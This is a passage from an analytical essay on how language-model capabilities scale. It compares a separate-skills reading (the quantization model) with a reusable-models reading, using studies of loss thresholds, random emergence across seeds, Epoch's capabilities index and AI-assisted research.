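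The researchers would have to record the method as well as the answer. Otherwise they would count a right answer as transfer even when it was reached another way. Eighteen of Novick and Holyoak's students, for example, found the size of the band, but mostly by other means.

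## What does each reading predict about further gains?

If larger models mostly accumulate separate skills, developers of the next generation will have to work on each field they care about separately. If larger models instead form compact internal models and reuse them, an advance in one field should help in many others.

Krakauer and colleagues make no forecast, and write that they have no theory of which tasks models will master just by growing ("more is more") and which require a change in the network's internal structure ("more is different"). Two of the contrasts in the table below draw on criteria in their paper. They define intelligence partly by how easily a system modifies its methods for new problems, and they would count a break in a scaling law as evidence of emergence. The other two contrasts are inferences from their distinction between "more with more" and "more with less".

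| Topic | Reading | Prediction | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where gains appear (inference) | Separate skills | In fields where developers add data and money | Better chemistry data raises chemistry scores and little else |
| | Reusable models | In many fields at once | Better chemistry data also raises scores in law and programming |
| Carry-over to new tasks (from the paper) | Separate skills | Poor | A model that adds perfectly in base 10 needs many examples to add in base 9 |
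| | Reusable models | Good | The same model needs only the new rule |
| Cost of the next skill (inference) | Separate skills | Stays level or rises | Each new skill takes at least as much training as the last |
| | Reusable models | Falls | Each new skill takes less training than the last |
| Trend lines (from the paper) | Separate skills | Continue | One scaling law fits small and large models |
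| | Reusable models | Break | The exponent changes at some size, along with the network's internal organisation |

Carry-over is the best test of the four because it is closest to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence. A break in a trend is weaker evidence, since developers can change a trend by altering the training data or spending faster. Both readings can be partly true of the same model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a patchwork method but reuses parts of that method in text that contains no explicit sum.

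### Scaling with separate skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues worked out what scaling would look like if everything a network learned came in separate pieces that it either has or doesn't. A piece might be a fact, an algorithm or a habit such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They call the pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. In their model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

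Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and that the probability of needing the *k*th most common skill is

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0.5, the most common skill is useful in 38% of predictions, the second in 14% and the hundredth in 0.04%.

A network that has learned the first *n* skills still does badly whenever it needs a later one. The probability of this is the sum of *p*ₖ for all *k* above *n*, which is roughly proportional to

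∫ₙ^∞ *k*^−(α+1) d*k* = *n*^−α/α.

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount in the cases where it applies, the remaining loss falls as *n*^−α, where *n* is the number of skills learned. With α = 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many skills, because 4^−0.5 = 1/2.

The training text has to grow even faster than the number of skills. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must see some fixed number of examples to learn any skill. With α = 0.5, the 400th skill is eight times rarer than the 100th, so the network needs eight times as much text to see enough examples of it:

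| Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Predictions that the next skill would fix | Training text needed (100 skills = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.04% | 1 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 0.005% | 8 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 0.0006% | 64 |

Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve in this way. On a benchmark that tested only the 101st skill, a model would go from failure to success in a single step, but that step would lower its share of unsolved predictions from 7.64% to 7.60%.

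For real language models, the returns diminish much faster. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills would lower the remaining loss by only 17%, and halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network sees a row of 100 binary digits and has to determine whether three particular digits include an odd number of 1s. A label identifies the subtask, and some subtasks are far more common than others. As the researchers increased network size or training data, performance on each subtask jumped abruptly from failure to success, generally starting with the most common subtasks. Meanwhile, the average loss fell along a power law.

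Real text fits the model less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once, though they concede that a smooth process without discrete skills might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the smallest model's weights. Many groups seemed to correspond to a recognisable skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the scaling law implied. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is only loose.

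The model allows a skill, or quantum, to be an efficient algorithm, so a network could have thousands of emergent capabilities in the strict sense and still lack emergent intelligence. The model assumes that skills are independent, so learning one never makes another easier, though Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may in fact depend on one another.

They also suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. With α = 0.5, a skill that helps in one prediction in a million would be about the 5,300th to be learned. But nobody has a reliable list of skills to rank. The researchers' method of finding skills used only tokens that a small model already predicted well, so it could not reveal skills that the model had not yet learned.

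### What sharing would change

A shared method would alter these results in one of two ways. Suppose that a network with 100 skills learns a method that solves half of the cases it still gets wrong, common and rare alike. The share of unsolved predictions falls at once from 7.6% to 3.8%, a drop that would otherwise have taken 300 more skills and eight times the text. The next halving still takes eight times as much text, because the network has to learn one by one the skills that the method doesn't cover.

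The slope changes only if the number of examples needed to learn each new skill keeps falling. Suppose that each skill a network learns makes later ones easier, so that the 100th skill takes a tenth as many examples as the first and the 10,000th takes a hundredth as many. The examples needed then fall as *k*^−0.5, while the skills' frequency falls as *k*^−1.5, so the text needed to reach the *k*th skill grows in proportion to *k*. Halving the remaining loss takes four times as much text instead of eight.

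If the loss curve is smooth, the model probably didn't learn one very broad method all at once. But the curve would also be smooth if the model steadily learned modest methods that several skills share, so a smooth curve doesn't show that skills are separate.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how much networks gain from longer training. The extra gain could arise because earlier skills reduce the training needed for later ones. But it could also arise as in the paper's Domino model, where skills form one after another like falling dominoes, which makes longer training more productive. A steeper slope than the quantization model predicts is therefore ambiguous evidence for reusable models.

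Skills can also depend on one another without sharing a general method. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model may therefore learn a common skill late because it depends on a rare one, and learning the rare one may make several others learnable. If scores on those skills rose together, an observer might attribute the gains to a new general method when the model had only learned the rare skill they all required.

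### Why single abilities are hard to date

Developers who can predict a model's average loss may still not know when it will acquire a particular ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues propose tracking abilities against loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

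Scores on four of the tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These tests consisted of exam questions and school mathematics problems in each language. The threshold on the exam questions did not depend on an all-or-nothing scoring rule.

A developer who knew the threshold for a task could use a scaling law to work out how much training reaching it would take. However, the threshold is hard to find without crossing it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on the same four tests. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the developers divide it into tokens.

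Loss can be a poor guide even when both of those stay the same, as Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English, and trained one copy of each further on Basque text alone and another on a mixture of four-fifths Basque and one-fifth English. The table gives their perplexity on Basque (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). In the pattern test, a model sees a few short lists, each followed by, for example, its largest number, and has to work out which number to pick from a new list.

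| Model | Further training | Perplexity on Basque | Score on Basque tests | Score on pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The larger Basque-only model predicted Basque slightly better than its counterpart but scored seven points lower on the Basque tests. The pattern test suggests it scored lower because training only on Basque had damaged the models' ability to pick up a task from examples. In the smaller model, the damage occurred within the first few training steps, thousands of steps before the scores on the Basque tests diverged. Including English in the first tenth of training prevented nearly all of the damage.

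Du and colleagues trained their models from scratch on one fixed mixture, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a loss threshold holds only for a particular way of training. The Basque experiment also somewhat supports the idea of reusable models, because damage to one general ability lowered the average score over four tests of different kinds. This support is limited because all four tests put solved examples before each question, and the models may only have become worse at following that format.

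The size of a model can also create a threshold. In the experiment with invented biographies (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*), a model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of them when they made up 30% of the training text or less. At 40%, it got 80% of the facts right. Longer training helped little below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still memorized almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times at a 20% share.

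Their explanation is that a model fills its limited capacity with the most useful patterns first. Suppose that using a unit of capacity for biographies reduces loss by 2 units, while using it for web text reduces loss by 5 in a small model, 3 in a medium one and 1 in a large one. Only the large model should store biographies. If the biographies become twice as common, using a unit of capacity for them reduces loss by 4, and the medium model should start storing them too.

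Such thresholds are partly predictable, because they fall as a power law with model size, but small models can still be a bad guide to large ones. A developer who tested a new dataset on a small model might see no benefit and discard it, even though a larger model would have learned a great deal from it. Models taught to calculate the slope of a line showed the same kind of threshold, so the effect isn't confined to memorized facts.

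Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of each of several small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the copies split into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. Above a minimum size, the share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

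To see how this affects a forecast, suppose that a model's chance of acquiring an ability is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four successive sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The ability first appears at the smallest size 30% of the time, at the second 32%, at the third 23% and at the fourth 12%. In the remaining 4% of cases it never appears. If many developers did this, most would see a sudden jump, but at different sizes.

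Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when they reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained it each time on news mixed with exam questions. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while others stayed near zero. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Copies of a model three times as large consistently relearned the skill.

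Another of their experiments tested whether networks learn shallow rules or general ones. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both kinds of rule. For "the bird that can sing has left", the correct, general rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "has the bird that can sing left?" The shallow rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the bird that sing has left?" On sentences where the two rules give different questions, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently applied the shallow rule. So for some abilities, a network's size and training data do not determine how well it generalizes.

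*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the randomness to how models learn sparse attention patterns. The study examined ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run. In some runs of the smaller models, they never appeared. Larger models acquired them earlier on average.

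The change came when attention heads began to focus on the few earlier tokens that mattered for the task. To check that this was the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after an ability appeared and inserted them into a copy of the model saved just before it appeared. The earlier copy then performed nearly as well as the later one.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head is a separate chance to find useful patterns, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one early. On an artificial task with long inputs, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the networks' attention towards the relevant parts of the input, the networks learned the task almost immediately. A better design could therefore make an ability appear much earlier without any increase in scale. The researchers see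 their results as support for the quantization model, but they studied only simple abilities in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### The record since 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The pace has held up since then. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), scored OpenAI's newer model at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

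Progress has evidently not stalled, but the index can't show whether models are accumulating separate skills or reusing general ones. An average of scores in five subjects rises by 3 points if every subject improves by 3, but also if one improves by 15 and the rest don't change. A forecaster would need to tell these two cases apart, but Epoch's method, though more elaborate than an average, also reduces each model to one number.

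Krakauer and colleagues argue that reusable models would break the trend relating performance to a system's size. Epoch plots its index against time instead, so the faster pace after April 2024 may not be such a break. A trend over time can also bend because developers spend more or change their methods, and models that reason at length before answering arrived during the same period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. With resources growing that quickly, steady gains are compatible with "more with more".

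The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists about the future of AI. It concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown, but it doesn't show what the experts got wrong. They may have underestimated how well models generalize, or how much money developers would spend on one skill after another.

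The institute's experts could also be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still be right about general ability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050. If skills are separate, benchmark scores could rise quickly for years before any model meets that standard in every occupation, because each occupation may need its own data. If models reuse what they learn, one should meet it sooner.

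Other evidence has similar gaps. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 fit the reusable-models reading better, but they may partly reflect practice on similar games. The falling price of a given benchmark score measures the cost of old skills, but the two readings differ on the cost of new ones.

A more informative test would add data in one field, keep the rest of the training fixed, and measure how performance changes in all the other fields. The experiment that trained Llama 2 on Basque was similar in that it varied only the share of English. Developers of leading models are best placed to run such tests at full scale.

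### Would gains stop without emergent intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues expect many of language models' capabilities to exceed people's, just as calculators have exceeded people at arithmetic for over a century. Their paper says only that emergent intelligence in these models is unproven, and it doesn't argue that the models' gains will soon stop.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if language models certainly lacked emergent intelligence. The quantization model is a counterexample, because its skills are entirely separate and its loss keeps falling towards the floor as long as the network and its training data grow. With α = 0.083, if a developer tripled the number of skills every year, the remaining loss would fall by only about 9% a year, even though the model would gain twice as many new skills each year as it already had. Most of the new skills would be rare in the training text,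 but rare skills can be valuable. For example, very few web pages depend on knowing how to diagnose an unusual disease, but that skill may matter a great deal to a hospital.

To predict an early end to progress, one would also have to assume that developers will soon run out of something they need, such as money, electricity, useful text or ways to check answers. They might, and Cunningham and colleagues note that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit the supply of computing. But this is a claim about resources, and people can accept or reject it whatever they think happens inside a language model.

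The separate-skills reading does support a more modest forecast, in which gains become more expensive and differ widely between fields. In fields where text is plentiful and answers are easy to check, developers can keep improving models by spending more, but progress could stall in fields with little training data.

A model with compact, reusable methods could also stop improving. Once it has mastered column addition, for example, making it larger can't improve its sums, and it may not discover another method as useful.

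Narrow skills might even speed up progress if AI systems apply them to AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared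 is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising. They also warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Any acceleration might also be brief. If training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing.
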